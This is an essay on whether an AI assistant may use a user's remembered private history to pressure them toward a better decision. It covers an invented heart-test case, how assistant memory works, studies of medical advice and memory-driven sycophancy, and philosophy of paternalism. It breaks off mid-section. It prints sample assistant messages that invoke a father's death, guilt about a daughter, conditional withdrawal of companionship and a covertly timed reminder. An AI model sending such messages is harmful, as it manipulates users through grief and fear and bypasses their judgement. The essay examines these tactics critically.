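# May an AI assistant use a person's private history to press them for their own good?

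## What is the question, and what does an assistant remember?

An AI assistant is a program, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude or Google's Gemini, that answers people in ordinary language and increasingly carries out tasks for them. At first, assistants started every conversation from nothing. The main ones now have memory, which means they store notes or past conversations about a user and use them in later replies. Because people tell assistants about their health, families, losses and fears, memory gives an assistant access to a person's private history, meaning what the person has disclosed about their life and what the system has inferred from it.

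Suppose an assistant is right that a user is about to make a bad decision, and its memory holds something that would change the user's mind. May the assistant use it? If so, how much emotional pressure may it apply by arousing fear, guilt, grief or loyalty? Doctors and psychiatrists have long faced similar questions about their patients, but it is newer for an adviser to keep a long written record of someone's private life and possibly talk to them every day.

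Persuasion is influence through reasons the person can weigh. Manipulation is influence that bypasses or misuses a person's judgement and is neither reasoned persuasion nor coercion, though philosophers dispute its exact definition. Coercion is getting someone to comply through force or a credible threat. Paternalism is putting one's own judgement in place of another person's, for that person's good, so a swindler who manipulates people for money is not a paternalist.

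### The case of Maria

In an invented case, Maria, who is 52, tells her assistant that she is going to cancel a follow-up heart test. Months earlier, she told it that her father ignored chest pain and died at 55, and that her daughter is afraid of losing her. We assume that keeping the appointment is, all things considered, the better decision for her. The assistant could send any of six messages.

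1. The plain advice: "I think you should keep the appointment. If something is wrong with your heart and nobody finds it, you could have a heart attack that treatment would have prevented."
2. The family-history message: "Your father had heart disease early in life, and that raises your own risk. It is a reason for you in particular to have this test."
3. The father's-death message: "Your father told himself the chest pain was nothing, and then he was dead at 55. You are 52, you are doing what he did, and you know how it ended."
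4. The daughter message: "Your daughter is already terrified of losing you. If you cancel, you are choosing to put her through that."
5. The conditional message: "I have liked being here for you all these months, but I can't go on like this with someone who won't look after herself. Keep the appointment and we can talk the way we always do."
6. The timed message: "Good morning, Maria. Today would be a good day to confirm your heart test." The assistant sends this on the anniversary of her father's death and does not say why it chose that day.

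The family-history message and the father's-death message use the same stored fact, which can be both evidence and pressure. A parent's early heart disease raises a person's own risk, so Maria would be reasoning badly if she ignored her father's, and a doctor who knew about it would bring it up. His death is also very likely one of the most painful things she has ever told anyone. A rule about which facts an assistant may mention cannot separate the two messages, because it would either block the evidence or allow the scare. The family-history message also carries emotion, since Maria can hardly read about her father's heart without remembering how he died. Any moral difference between the messages must therefore lie in how the assistant uses the fact.

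The daughter's fear is poorer evidence because it has no bearing on whether anything is wrong with Maria's heart. It is still relevant to what is at stake, since Maria presumably cares what happens to her daughter. An assistant could mention the fear for that reason, but the wording above uses it to accuse her.

The conditional message needs hardly any stored facts. It relies on whatever attachment Maria has formed over months of conversation, which the assistant turns into something she could lose. The timed message mentions no private facts, and a stranger would read it as a routine reminder, but the assistant used her private history to choose the date.

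The example stipulates that Maria ought to go, so anyone who objects to the message about her father's death must be objecting to the method. Without that stipulation, most people would first object that the assistant may be wrong, since it has not examined her and she may have reasons she has not mentioned. That is a good objection, but it also applies to the plain advice, and it leaves open whether retelling her father's death is a decent way to treat her. No real assistant's advice is guaranteed to be correct, so a message that would be acceptable under the stipulation might still be a bad one for a real product to send.

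### How assistant memory works

Companies have begun to advertise memory as a way for an assistant to know its user, as Gaertner (2026) shows in *A Durable Synthesis of You*. In 2024 OpenAI promised only to save users from repeating information. By April 2025 the head of Microsoft AI wrote that its Copilot assistant "remembers not just what you said, but who you are". Gaertner observes that knowing someone sounds like something a friend does, but a log, unlike a friend, doesn't forget, misremember or check in.

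The mechanism is closer to a log. A language model, the program that writes an assistant's replies, works from a text input, and an ordinary conversation does not change the model. Memory is text that the system keeps outside the model. It affects a reply only if it reaches the input, which takes four steps.

The system first extracts information to keep. OpenAI's *Dreaming*, an announcement from June 2026, describes how this process changed in ChatGPT. The original feature wrote notes during a conversation and relied on strong cues, such as an instruction to remember a trip to Singapore in July. In April 2025 OpenAI added a background process called dreaming, which builds a picture of the user from many past chats without waiting for a request. The 2026 version makes dreaming the foundation of ChatGPT's memory. Claude saves notes during a conversation, and users can also tell it to remember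 something, according to Anthropic's help page *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context*.

ChatGPT's older memory system stores a list of separate entries, and the newer one keeps a summary that it continually revises. Claude keeps a set of topics. The original conversations usually stay in the user's history too, and the assistant may be able to draw on them directly. ChatGPT can also use content from connected apps such as Gmail, and Google lets users connect Gemini to their email, calendar, photos and search history, offering "insights about you, your relationships, and people in your world". An assistant with access to Maria's calendar might find the anniversary of her father's death, even if she had never mentioned the date.

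When Maria writes a new message, the system retrieves stored material that seems relevant to it. According to OpenAI's help page *Memory in ChatGPT*, ChatGPT searches a user's history only when this is likely to improve the response. Claude can search old chats by retrieval-augmented generation, in which software finds relevant passages and gives them to the model before it writes. A message about cancelling a heart test would plausibly lead the system to retrieve an old conversation about chest pain.

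Finally, the system adds what it has found to the model's input. OpenAI says relevant information from past conversations "may be added to new ones". The model then writes its reply using both the old and new text. As the companies describe it, this process doesn't mark the sentence about Maria's father as a risk factor to cite or as a grief to leave alone. Whether the model writes the family-history message or the father's-death message depends on how the developer has trained and instructed it.

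OpenAI's published goals for memory give little guidance on that choice. OpenAI tests whether ChatGPT carries useful context forward, follows preferences and stays current. In one example, the model earns a reward for correctly using what a user has said about their camera equipment. Users can also forbid a subject, and OpenAI's example is an instruction not to bring up someone called Stan again. But none of the three goals covers a memory that is relevant, accurate and painful. The goal of staying current matters especially for the timed message. The newer system changes "You're going to Singapore in July" to the past tense once the trip is over, and software that tracks dates like this has most of what it would need to pick an anniversary.

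### What the stored notes contain

The most detailed evidence comes from *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Das and colleagues, 2026), which examined 2,050 ChatGPT memory entries. Eighty users, nearly all in Europe or the United States, obtained their records under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and donated them; 65 had memory entries. The researchers searched the user's message before each entry for words such as "remember", "store" and "forget". They found an explicit request in 84 cases, or 4%, and ChatGPT had created the other 96% unprompted.

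A keyword search will miss requests phrased in other words, so the true figure could be somewhat below 96%, though it is unlikely to be far below. Zaman and Hoque (2026), in *Vulnerabilities in Personalization*, found a figure of 95% across 7,051 entries from 766 users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, using a search that allowed for misspellings and several languages.

Dash and colleagues had GPT-4o, another OpenAI model, sort the entries by content using legal definitions. It found personal data, as EU law defines it, in 28% of entries, most often names and details of a person's economic, social or cultural identity, and specially protected data, such as health, sexual orientation and religious belief, in 7% of entries. Health was the most common protected kind, and 35% of users had some health information saved. These percentages are rough, because when two of the researchers labelled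 100 entries by hand, their labels matched the model's only 73% of the time on average.

The same study found psychological insights, meaning what users wanted, intended, felt or believed, in 52% of entries. Many of these need not be intimate, since nearly three quarters recorded a desire, a category that includes any preference or goal. Emotions appeared in 153 entries, about 7% of the total. Some of those are very private. One records a user's fear of failure over major career decisions, and another a user who feels lonely at times "despite having friends and family". A note that Maria's daughter is afraid of losing her would fit among them.

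Zaman and Hoque report a much higher share of health-related entries, 41%, but the figure is hard to accept. Most of those entries held an age, gender or occupation that someone had given as background to a health question. On the researchers' own five-point risk scale, 82% of all entries received the lowest score, meant for text with no personal health data, which would put the share nearer 18%. Their examples are more useful than the total. In one, a passing question about a cough became a note that the user has a persistent cough, with no record of the circumstances in which the person had asked. The same could happen to Maria. Her daughter may have said something frightened once, in a bad week, and the note would still describe an ongoing fear months later, when the assistant composed the daughter message.

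Most entries follow from what users said. The conference version of *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* uses GPT-4o to compare each entry with the user's full history. GPT-4o classified 77% as directly stated or paraphrased and 14% as reasonable inferences, which leaves 9% with weak support or none. Some of that 9% reflects a limit of the method, because GPT-4o could not see files users had uploaded. Other entries were guesses. For example, when a user asked for bands like Nirvana, ChatGPT noted that the user likes Nirvana.

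Both studies describe ChatGPT's older list of saved notes. OpenAI has since made the background summary the default. Zaman and Hoque believe that the data users can export no longer includes the entries, which would make the count hard to repeat.

### What users can see and delete

Whether Maria's assistant would have access to her father's death depends partly on the product. By default, Claude does not store sensitive topics such as health or religious belief in its memory. Anthropic's August 2026 announcement, *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it*, introduced a setting that lets users include them, with a notice each time Claude saves one. Claude never saves certain things, including criminal history and government ID numbers. So with the default settings, Claude's memory should not contain Maria's heart test, and probably not her father's chest pain. It is less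 clear whether it would contain the daughter, because Claude does keep notes on the people in a user's life. The old conversation would also remain in Maria's history, and Claude can search it if she has a paid plan and asks it to. ChatGPT does not exclude sensitive topics by default, and OpenAI warns that sensitive information can appear in its memory if a user shares it.

All three companies let users inspect and correct what the assistant has kept. Claude lists its topics in the settings, where users can read, edit or delete each one. Google added a similar page to Gemini in November 2026, which sorts personal details under headings such as relationships and shows a history of changes. Keverenge (2026), in *Google rolls out Gemini Memory summary to let you see and edit*, notes that Google officially limits the page to paying adults in the United States, though it also worked on a free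 account abroad. ChatGPT shows a summary that users can correct, but OpenAI says the summary may leave out details that are less relevant or "unsuitable for the summary".

Deleting a fact takes more work than finding it. ChatGPT's "Don't mention this again" option makes the assistant refer to something less often but doesn't delete the source. To remove every record of her father's death, Maria would have to delete the saved note, the chat where she talked about it, and any file or connected email that mentions it. Deleting a chat in Claude does not remove the notes Claude made from it. Google tells Gemini users to delete the chats and also disconnect the app that holds the information, because doing only one may leave Gemini with a copy.

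These controls would help Maria most with the message about the father's death, because she would recognise the story and could find the note. They would help her least with the timed message, because she could read her entire memory summary and still not learn why the reminder came that morning. ChatGPT can list the sources behind a reply, but OpenAI cautions that the list may not show every factor that shaped it.

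## How could an assistant know that it is right about someone's good?

Maria's case is set up so that keeping the appointment is better for her. A real assistant would have to work out whether it is, and being "right about her wellbeing" involves three claims that need different evidence.

To know that Maria should keep her appointment, an assistant would have to be right about three claims. The first is the factual claim that the test detects disease that doctors can treat. Medical research can establish this for people like Maria, although she may not have mentioned a detail that makes her unlike them. The second is a forecast that she will regret cancelling. This is harder to establish because regret depends partly on luck. If she cancels and stays well, she will probably be glad she skipped the test, even if skipping it was reckless. The third is a value judgement that extra years of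 life matter more to her than avoiding weeks of dread. Cardiology cannot establish this, so an assistant could know more medicine than her doctor and still be wrong about what she would give up to avoid the dread.

### What would be good for Maria?

Philosophers usually sort theories of wellbeing into three families. Hedonists hold that a life goes well to the extent that it contains more pleasure than suffering. Desire theorists hold that it goes well to the extent that the person living it gets what they want, and many count only the desires a person would have if they knew the facts and thought clearly. Objective-list theorists hold that some things, such as health, knowledge and friendship, are good for people whether or not they want or enjoy them.

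The theories usually agree about heart tests, because untreated heart disease threatens a person's pleasures, plans and health. But suppose the test is unlikely to find anything, the wait would make Maria miserable for weeks, and she has said for years that she would rather not know about an illness in advance. A hedonist would weigh the near-certain misery against a small chance of many more enjoyable years, and could decide either way. A desire theorist would probably favour cancelling the test, unless Maria would change her mind if she learned the odds or has a stronger wish to be there for her daughter. An objective-list theorist would count health and knowledge in favour of the test even if Maria cares about neither. But many such lists also include running one's own life, so her refusal would carry some weight too.

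Even on the hedonist's theory, an assistant could not tell what is good for Maria from her mood. She may feel relieved as soon as she decides to cancel, but the relief might last only a day. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) reports that, in a month-long experiment, users felt more positive during conversations with an AI that sought a relationship with them than with one that avoided it. The benefit shrank with repetition, and the users' longer-term psychosocial health did not improve.

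On a desire theory, the assistant needs to know what Maria wants, which she may not have said. *Behavior Latticing* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes software that infers people's motives from records of what they do. On a scale from −3 to 3, its inferences scored 1.17 for depth and 1.30 for accuracy, while those of an earlier system scored −0.37 and 1.72. The researchers consider the accuracy comparable, but 1.30 is far from the top of the scale. The paper also gives the example of someone who juggles administrative tasks. They look overcommitted if they also volunteer for extra work, but look like a procrastinator if they have left more important work unfinished. Similarly, Maria's cancellation looks like denial next to the note about her father, but might look like a considered choice next to a note about a bad hospital stay.

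### How accurate is AI advice?

*Tailored to you* (2026) cites an experiment by Luettgau and colleagues in which people reported following an AI's advice on health, careers and relationships after a 20-minute conversation. Most of the good evidence on the accuracy of AI advice concerns health, where there is often a correct answer to compare it with.

In *Large language models provide unsafe answers to patient-posed medical questions* (2025), doctors reviewed 888 chatbot answers to patients' questions and judged between 5% and 13% of them unsafe, depending on the model. Claude had the lowest rate, and GPT-4o and Llama 3 70B had the highest. Those models are now old, but some newer results also look poor. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* reports a test of OpenAI's consumer health tool, launched in January 2026, on 60 cases written by clinicians. The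 tool recommended less urgent care than was needed in 52% of emergencies.

The test may have caused some of those failures. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) reports that more natural conversation raised accuracy by 6.4 percentage points, and that making a model choose from options A to D could cause errors. On a single case, changing only the answer format could move a model from 0% to 100% correct. Written cases also make a model look better than it would in real use, because whoever wrote the case has already decided which facts matter, which Maria would have to do herself.

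In *SymptomAI*, Breda, Yousif and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 13,917 Fitbit app users to one of five versions of an assistant built on Google's Gemini. The users described their real symptoms to it between June 2025 and April 2026. One version, running Gemini 2.0 Flash with almost no special instructions, let the user lead the conversation. The other four made sure to get more information, mostly by asking questions. For 517 people who had reported a diagnosis from a health professional, doctors checked whether the assistant's five suggested diagnoses included it. The four versions that sought more information were about 28% more accurate on average than the user-led one.

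The assistant's lists were also more accurate than those of doctors who read the same conversations, although those doctors could not examine the patients or ask their own questions. The difference between the versions matters more for Maria's case than the comparison with doctors. Breda and colleagues note that most consumer assistants let the user lead, and Maria just says that she is cancelling. An assistant that asked why, and whether she had any symptoms, would have a better basis for its advice than one that immediately tried to persuade her.

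A correct diagnosis doesn't settle what to do. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) tested AI recommendations on 100 cases adapted from questions doctors sent to specialists. Following the recommendations could have caused severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the system. More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions, such as failing to recommend a necessary test. Doing nothing could have caused severe harm in 37% of cases, a higher rate than for any of the systems.

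In a randomised study by the same researchers, 101 US physicians did better on cases when they used GPT-5.4 than when they used conventional resources, but they still scored below leading models working alone. They often left out good recommendations that GPT-5.4 had given them. Patients might well do worse, since they know less about which recommendations matter.

A model that does better on average may still be wrong about Maria, which weakens the argument that a more forceful assistant would help people who ignore good advice. Wu and colleagues warn that models cannot reliably signal when they are uncertain. Every model also did worse when the researchers changed details of a case, such as the patient's past medical history, in ways that specialists had confirmed should not affect the recommendation. Memory adds many such details to a model's input.

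An accurate model can also be biased in one direction. *Directional AI Advice* (2026) describes an experiment that gave randomly chosen patients access to a chatbot. This access affected their care by changing what they knew and what they asked their doctors for. The paper attributes the direction of the changes to defensive guardrails from the model's training, and adds that developers' aims may differ from those of the health system. If training has made an assistant cautious, it might tell almost anyone to keep a medical appointment, so its advice to Maria would be weak evidence about what is best for her.

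The newest of these tests ran in May and June 2026, and models released since then probably make fewer medical errors. But they still could not account for a symptom Maria hasn't mentioned, or work out from medical knowledge alone how much she minds the dread.

### Does memory improve the assistant's judgement?

Memory supplies some useful evidence, such as the age at which Maria's father died. But it can also make a model more likely to agree with its user when it shouldn't, which researchers call sycophancy.

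Jain, Park and colleagues at MIT and Penn State (2025), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, had 38 US college students use a chatbot for two weeks. The researchers then generated answers to requests for personal advice with and without information from those conversations, and another model judged whether each answer was too ready to take the user's side. Adding a memory profile, a summary of what the chatbot had learned about the student, increased this kind of agreement by 45% in Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33% in Claude Sonnet 4 and 16% in GPT 4.1 Mini. It made no significant difference in Llama 4 Scout or GPT 5.1. The sample was small and young, but the result for GPT 5.1 suggests that developers can avoid the problem.

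Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues (2026) found much higher rates in *PersistBench*, which gave 18 models questions that called for an objective answer, along with stored notes about the user's beliefs or identity. The median model answered sycophantically in about 98% of cases. GPT-5.2 did best, at 59%, and Gemini 3 Pro failed every time. These rates don't reflect everyday use, because the researchers searched for cases that would provoke failures and counted a model as failing if any of three answers was sycophantic. But failures fell substantially when memory was switched off, so the notes were causing many of them.

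When the researchers gave the models only memories that closely matched the question, the average rate of sycophantic failure fell from 88% to 14%, but the models then failed 97% of the tasks that required memory, up from 20%. A filter that strict might keep Maria's opinions out of the answer, but it could also leave out her father's heart disease. The researchers got a better balance by telling the models never to treat a user's beliefs as facts and to separate relevant memories from irrelevant ones.

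In Maria's case, sycophancy would most likely lead the assistant to go along with the cancellation. It could also make the assistant too sure that she needs the test. If its notes say that Maria believes she is bound to die as her father did, the assistant might treat her fear as a medical finding. It cannot use the notes to check her beliefs independently, since most of them came from her.

### What if Maria lets the assistant decide?

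Maria could avoid the disagreement by asking the assistant what she ought to care about. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) looked for this kind of delegation in 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025. The researchers used Claude Opus 4.5 to rate whether a conversation could distort a user's beliefs, value judgements or actions. Severe cases of users handing over their value judgements occurred in fewer than one in a thousand conversations. At least moderate potential for one of the three distortions was more common in personal matters, at about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle and 5% of those on health and wellness.

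Users who handed value judgements over to Claude asked questions such as "am I wrong" and rarely challenged the answer. The researchers found no clear case of a user adopting a value judgement that was not their own, but they could detect one only if the user said so in the same conversation. They did find users who sent messages Claude had drafted and later regretted it, saying things such as "it wasn't me". A forecast of Maria's regret should therefore allow for the chance that she will regret giving in.

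Her approval would not show that the assistant had judged correctly either. In a separate set of user-rated conversations, those with moderate or severe potential for distortion received a higher share of positive ratings than average. A company that relied on such ratings could mistake its assistant's decisive tone for good judgment about what matters to people.

Sharma and colleagues argue that people must discover their values for themselves, and that an AI which substitutes its own judgements risks disempowering them, even if it means well. An objective-list theorist would reply that some things are good for Maria whatever she discovers. That may be true, but the assistant would still need to know how those goods compare in her life, and she usually has better evidence about that. Sharma and colleagues also count false beliefs as disempowering, so their argument doesn't support staying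 silent. If Maria thinks her father's illness has no bearing on her own risk, correcting her would help her act on her own values.

### When would pressing be worth it?

A simple calculation shows how much depends on the assistant's reliability. All the numbers in it are invented. Let p be the chance that the assistant is right, b the benefit to a person who changes course when it is right, and h the harm to a person who changes course when it is wrong. Let q be the extra share of people whom pressure moves beyond those whom plain advice would move. Finally, let c be the cost in lost trust each time the assistant applies pressure. Pressing then does more good than plain advice only if

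q[pb − (1 − p)h] > c.

The benefit and the harm come only from the people who change their minds because of the pressure, whereas everyone the assistant presses bears the cost in trust. If b and h are both 1 and q is 0.2, the left side is 0.16 when p is 0.9 and 0.04 when p is 0.6. With a trust cost of 0.1, pressing pays in the first case and fails in the second. The results for 1,000 users are easier to picture:

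| Chance of being right | People moved to a better decision | People moved to a worse decision | Net benefit before trust cost | Net benefit after trust cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 180 | 20 | 160 | 60 |
| 0.75 | 150 | 50 | 100 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 120 | 80 | 40 | −60 |

The break-even point here is 0.75, which is harder to reach than it looks if the fact, the forecast and the value judgement must all be correct. If their chances of being correct are 0.95, 0.85 and 0.8, and their errors are independent, the chance that all three are correct is about 0.65. If the errors tend to occur together, the chance is higher, but it cannot exceed 0.8.

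The calculation also assumes that pressure works equally well whether the assistant is right or wrong. People with good reasons to refuse may be harder to persuade, which would reduce the harm. But a frightening story about a dead father could sway Maria whether or not she needs the test.

Higher stakes strengthen the case for pressing. If the benefit is 5 and the other numbers stay the same, the formula supports pressing even when p is 0.3, which means the assistant is probably wrong. Acting on such odds is sometimes reasonable, as with a fire alarm that is usually false. But to set the benefit at 5, the assistant must first decide how Maria's extra years compare with her dread, which is the value judgement it was unsure about. Someone might also object to frightening her on those odds whatever the expected benefit, and the formula doesn't account for that objection.

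Here, p should be the share of the assistant's confident judgments that are right. No assistant can follow a rule to press only when it is right, because it can't tell its confident mistakes from its confident successes. If it is 90% confident in each of 1,000 cases but right in only 600, p is 0.6 and the bottom row of the table applies. Maria is one of the 600 by assumption, but an assistant following the same policy would press the other 400 just as confidently. Unlike a friend who presses Maria, a company that trains an assistant to press is deciding for everyone who uses it. To find out whether the policy helps, the company would have to compare later outcomes for people who were pressed with those for similar people who received plain advice.

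## Does being right justify pressing someone to change a decision?

Suppose again that the assistant is right and Maria ought to keep her appointment. Almost everyone who writes about paternalism would agree that this is a good reason to tell her so. They disagree about what the assistant may do if she listens and still wants to cancel.

### Mill on entreating and compelling

John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that society may force an adult to do something only to prevent harm to other people. Others may protest, reason, persuade and plead for the adult's own good, but they may not use force or punish a refusal. Mill thought people should advise each other more frankly than good manners allowed, even unasked, as long as the person concerned remained "the final judge".

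This rule clearly permits the plain advice and the family-history message. It may also permit the message about the father's death, because entreaty is usually emotional and Mill didn't limit how emotional it could be. But he was mainly worried about laws and public opinion, and he had no reason to consider an adviser that keeps a record of what someone fears.

The conditional message is harder to justify. Mill accepted that people may avoid a foolish person whose company they dislike, but he objected to their doing so as a punishment. An assistant can talk to Maria equally well whether or not she has the test, so it would be withdrawing its company purely to make her comply. *Blurred lines* (Hertzberg, Heggestad and Magelssen, 2023) describes a Norwegian home-care service that told a man living in squalor it would stop caring for him unless he accepted help with housekeeping. But the dirt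 made it hard to look after his wounds, so the condition was related to his care.

Mill also thought that people whose bad habits make their families miserable can deserve reproach for unkindness, unless they are putting themselves first only to a reasonable degree. His principle would therefore let the assistant mention Maria's daughter. But it also raises the question of how much medical testing a mother must put up with for her daughter's peace of mind, and in the daughter message the assistant blames Maria without asking that question.

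Gerald Dworkin, in his 1972 essay *Paternalism*, found two arguments in Mill for letting people make their own decisions even when they are wrong. The first is that people know and care more about their own lives than outsiders do, so outsiders who interfere will usually do more harm than good. The second is that choosing for oneself is valuable whatever the result. Dworkin pointed out that the first argument can only create a presumption against interfering, because outsiders are sometimes right. We have assumed that the assistant is right about Maria, so anyone who still objects to forcing her must rely mostly on the second. Dworkin thought that even the second argument leaves room for some paternalism.

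### When may someone override a bad choice?

Dworkin's Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, *Paternalism*, defines paternalism as interfering with someone's liberty or autonomy, without their consent, and only because one believes it will do them good. Plain advice doesn't interfere with Maria's liberty, but the conditional message probably does, since Dworkin counts imposing conditions as a clear example of interference. The message about her father's death is harder to classify. Maria can still cancel after reading it, so it is paternalistic only if using her grief to press her interferes with her autonomy.

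Dworkin argues that a benefit alone doesn't justify paternalism, because how the benefit comes about also matters. Good that someone has asked for differs morally from good "thrust upon them against their will". This leaves open whether there are exceptions.

The philosopher Joel Feinberg accepted interfering with people for their own good when their choices are not fully voluntary, a position known as soft paternalism. The standard example comes from Mill. If a man is about to step onto a broken bridge and nobody can warn him in a language he understands, a bystander may hold him back to find out whether he knows the bridge is broken. If he knows and still wants to cross, a soft paternalist must let him go, though a hard paternalist would sometimes stop him anyway.

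For a soft paternalist, much depends on why Maria is cancelling. If she has never realised that her father's illness raises her own risk, the assistant should tell her. If she is panicking, it might suggest that she wait a day before deciding. But ordinary fear can't make a choice involuntary, or hardly any medical decision would be voluntary. And if fear is distorting her judgement, frightening her more is unlikely to restore it. *The Duty Against Paternalism* objects to soft paternalism, arguing that even a defective choice deserves protection because people can be free without being fully rational.

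Sarah Conly's *Against Autonomy* defends overriding choices that defeat people's own aims. Someone who wants a long life but keeps smoking is choosing badly by their own standards, and Conly thinks it can be right to make such people do what serves their goals. She has argued that the disrespect lies in leaving people unprotected from themselves. This argument supports getting Maria to the test if she wants above all to be around for her daughter, but not if she would really rather not know about an illness.

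Conly mostly defends laws, which people can read and campaign against, but the timed message would work on Maria without her noticing. Fleisje (2023) argues in *Paternalistic persuasion* that a patient can object to open coercion but not to an influence they haven't detected. Hidden influence is therefore probably not always milder than open coercion.

### Can giving reasons be paternalistic?

Seana Shiffrin thinks paternalism is wrong because it substitutes one's own judgement for another person's. Fleisje retells her example, in which a man asks an acquaintance to help him build some shelves, and she thinks he ought to practise doing it himself. If she refuses without saying why, she is being paternalistic, but if she explains, she respects his ability to reason. Similarly, if Maria asks her assistant to cancel the appointment, on Shiffrin's view it should not quietly fail to do so, though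 it could explain why it thinks she should go. Fleisje asks what happens if the man hears the reasons, rejects them and still gets no help. That case matters most for Maria, but Shiffrin doesn't discuss it.

Tsai (2014), in *Rational Persuasion as Paternalism*, argues that even giving reasons can be paternalistic. This happens when the speaker acts out of concern and distrust, conveys that the other person can't weigh the reasons alone, and takes away their chance to try. Suppose Maria says she has been wondering about cancelling, and the assistant immediately replies with eight well-organised arguments against it. Every argument might be sound, but she has lost the chance to think of any of them herself. An assistant could easily do this often, because it answers within seconds and can discuss a subject indefinitely. It could avoid some of the problem by first asking Maria what she has already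 considered.

Philosophers have disputed Tsai's explanation. *Rational Persuasion, Paternalism, and Respect* accepts that reasoned argument can be objectionable, but holds that it is wrong when it goes against the person's will. On that account, an assistant may give Maria eight arguments if she has asked for them all, but shouldn't give even one if she has said she doesn't want to discuss her decision. An assistant can also say too little. Galley (2026), writing about moral disagreement in *The Ethics of Persuasion*, treats offering someone reasons as an essential way of recognising them as a rational agent. An assistant that cancelled the test without comment might be treating Maria as someone not worth arguing with.

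### How medicine came to let patients refuse

Until the second half of the twentieth century, doctors commonly made decisions without involving their patients. *Beneficent Persuasion* (Swindell, McGuire and Halpern, 2010) attributes the change to notorious abuses and to a growing recognition that medical values aren't the only ones that matter in a decision. Doctors now need informed consent, which means they must explain a treatment and its risks, and the patient must freely agree to it. Many doctors also aim for shared decision-making, in which they provide facts and often a recommendation, and the patient decides.

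Consent depends on decision-making capacity, the ability to understand, weigh and communicate a particular decision. Someone may have the capacity to refuse a blood test but not to decide about major surgery. Capacity concerns how a person reaches a decision, and the decision need not be a good one. Under the Mental Capacity Act 2005, which applies in England and Wales, an unwise decision does not by itself show that someone lacks capacity. A competent patient could refuse a heart test because she hates the waiting room. Her doctor could tell her that this is a terrible reason, but could not test her without her consent.

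So being wrong doesn't show that Maria lacks capacity. If she seemed confused or delusional, the assistant would have reason to direct her to someone who could assess her. It would still have no right to decide for her, because the law gives that role to particular people, such as a doctor or a representative she has appointed.

In practice, health workers don't always follow these principles. One Norwegian care worker in the study by Hertzberg and colleagues said she would call emergency services for a patient whose life was in danger, even if the patient was lucid and told her not to. She and her colleagues felt terrible about overruling people in their own homes. For smaller matters such as washing or eating, they relied on what they called "sweet-talking and coaxing", which included humour, distraction and sometimes a reward.

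### The medical case for active persuasion

Swindell and colleagues think that shared decision-making mistakenly assumes that because patients know best what they want from life, they reliably choose what will get it for them. In one of their examples, a patient who wants to live as long as possible skips bowel-cancer screening because it is inconvenient. When one option clearly serves a patient's goals best, the authors want doctors to use the psychology of decision-making to steer the patient towards it.

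Some of their techniques resemble the messages in Maria's case. They suggest showing patients on ventilators to smokers, and encouraging smokers to imagine the regret they would feel towards their children if they developed lung cancer. They also suggest giving the relative reduction in deaths when recommending mammograms, but the absolute reduction when discouraging a healthy person from having a full-body scan. If a treatment cuts a risk from 2 in 1,000 to 1 in 1,000, saying that it halves the risk sounds far more impressive than saying that it lowers the risk by 1 in 1,000. Choosing whichever figure produces the desired answer is hard to reconcile with helping patients see their situation clearly.

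The authors do set limits. Doctors must serve the patient's goals, not their own. When the best choice is uncertain or depends on competing values, a doctor should explain the bias that may be affecting the patient without pushing for either option. But the authors admit that clear-cut cases may be rare, and they partly loosen this limit for a patient with advanced lung disease who refuses a permanent catheter. It is unclear what would be best for her, yet they say that if explaining the possible bias doesn't change her mind, some clinicians may choose to present the consequences starkly, perhaps with pictures.

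They also argue that persuasion is unavoidable because doctors have to present the options in some order. Some order is unavoidable, but doctors don't have to show a patient someone on a ventilator or bring up a dead father.

Another of their examples gives a reason not to send Maria the message about her father's death. A pregnant doctor carefully decides against amniocentesis, a test that carries some risk, then changes her mind after seeing one baby with a chromosomal abnormality. They would point out all the healthy children around her, to counter the influence of a single vivid case. Maria already has a vivid case in mind, her father's. If she is cancelling because she can't bear to find out that she is ill like him, retelling his death could make that fear worse.

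Shaw and Elger (2013) argue in *Evidence-Based Persuasion* that doctors must always try to remove a patient's biases, may usually recommend an option with evidence and reasons, and may create a new bias only in rare cases. According to a summary in Science-Based Medicine's *Two Viewpoints*, they also advise doctors to use reason rather than emotion, though an emotional appeal can sometimes counterbalance an emotion the patient already has. If Maria's decision comes from dread of the test, reassuring her about what it involves would counterbalance that dread better than adding to it.

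Medical students are divided about much milder forms of influence. Muckler, Thomas and colleagues (2025), in *Medical Students’ Attitudes and Experiences Regarding Persuasion of Patients by Physicians*, surveyed 237 students at one US medical school, defining persuasion as using reasoning to change a patient's mind after a recommendation. About 56% thought doctors should generally try to persuade a patient who rejects advice that would be good for their health. Just under half supported persuading a high-risk patient who declined a statin, a drug that lowers cholesterol, and 64% supported persuading a patient who wanted to leave hospital during treatment for a heart attack. Students who thought of health as an objective biological condition were more likely to support persuasion in general. Lauris Kaldjian, who worked on the survey, writes in a teaching handout, *Ethics of Persuasion in Shared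 Decision Making* (2025), that how clinicians influence patients depends on what they believe about health and about which risks and burdens are worth accepting.

Patients may be more wary of emotional appeals than of persuasion in general. Schoenborn, Hannum and colleagues (2024), in *Older Women's Perspectives on the Ethics of Persuasion in Doctor-Patient Communication*, interviewed 20 women in the Baltimore area about decisions such as whether to move house after several falls. The women had mixed views on persuasion, but accepted it more readily when the harm was severe and certain. They reacted worst to emotional appeals and were more comfortable with facts and stories about other patients. According to a news report, *Ethical Considerations if Doctors Persuade Patients*, they did not accept guilt trips or scare tactics. Twenty interviews can't show what most patients think, but the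 father's-death message and the daughter message use tactics that these women disliked.

### Convincing patients and wearing them down

Fleisje drew on about 200 filmed encounters at a Norwegian hospital, found 10 in which the patient was reluctant to follow the doctor's suggestion, and analysed what the doctors said in three of them to distinguish between recommending, convincing and persuading.

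A doctor who recommends a treatment gives a professional opinion and leaves the choice to the patient. In Fleisje's example, a pregnant woman had earlier surgery to remove growths from her womb, which made labour dangerous. Her doctor advised a caesarean but said the staff would try to arrange a vaginal birth if she really wanted one. She chose the caesarean.

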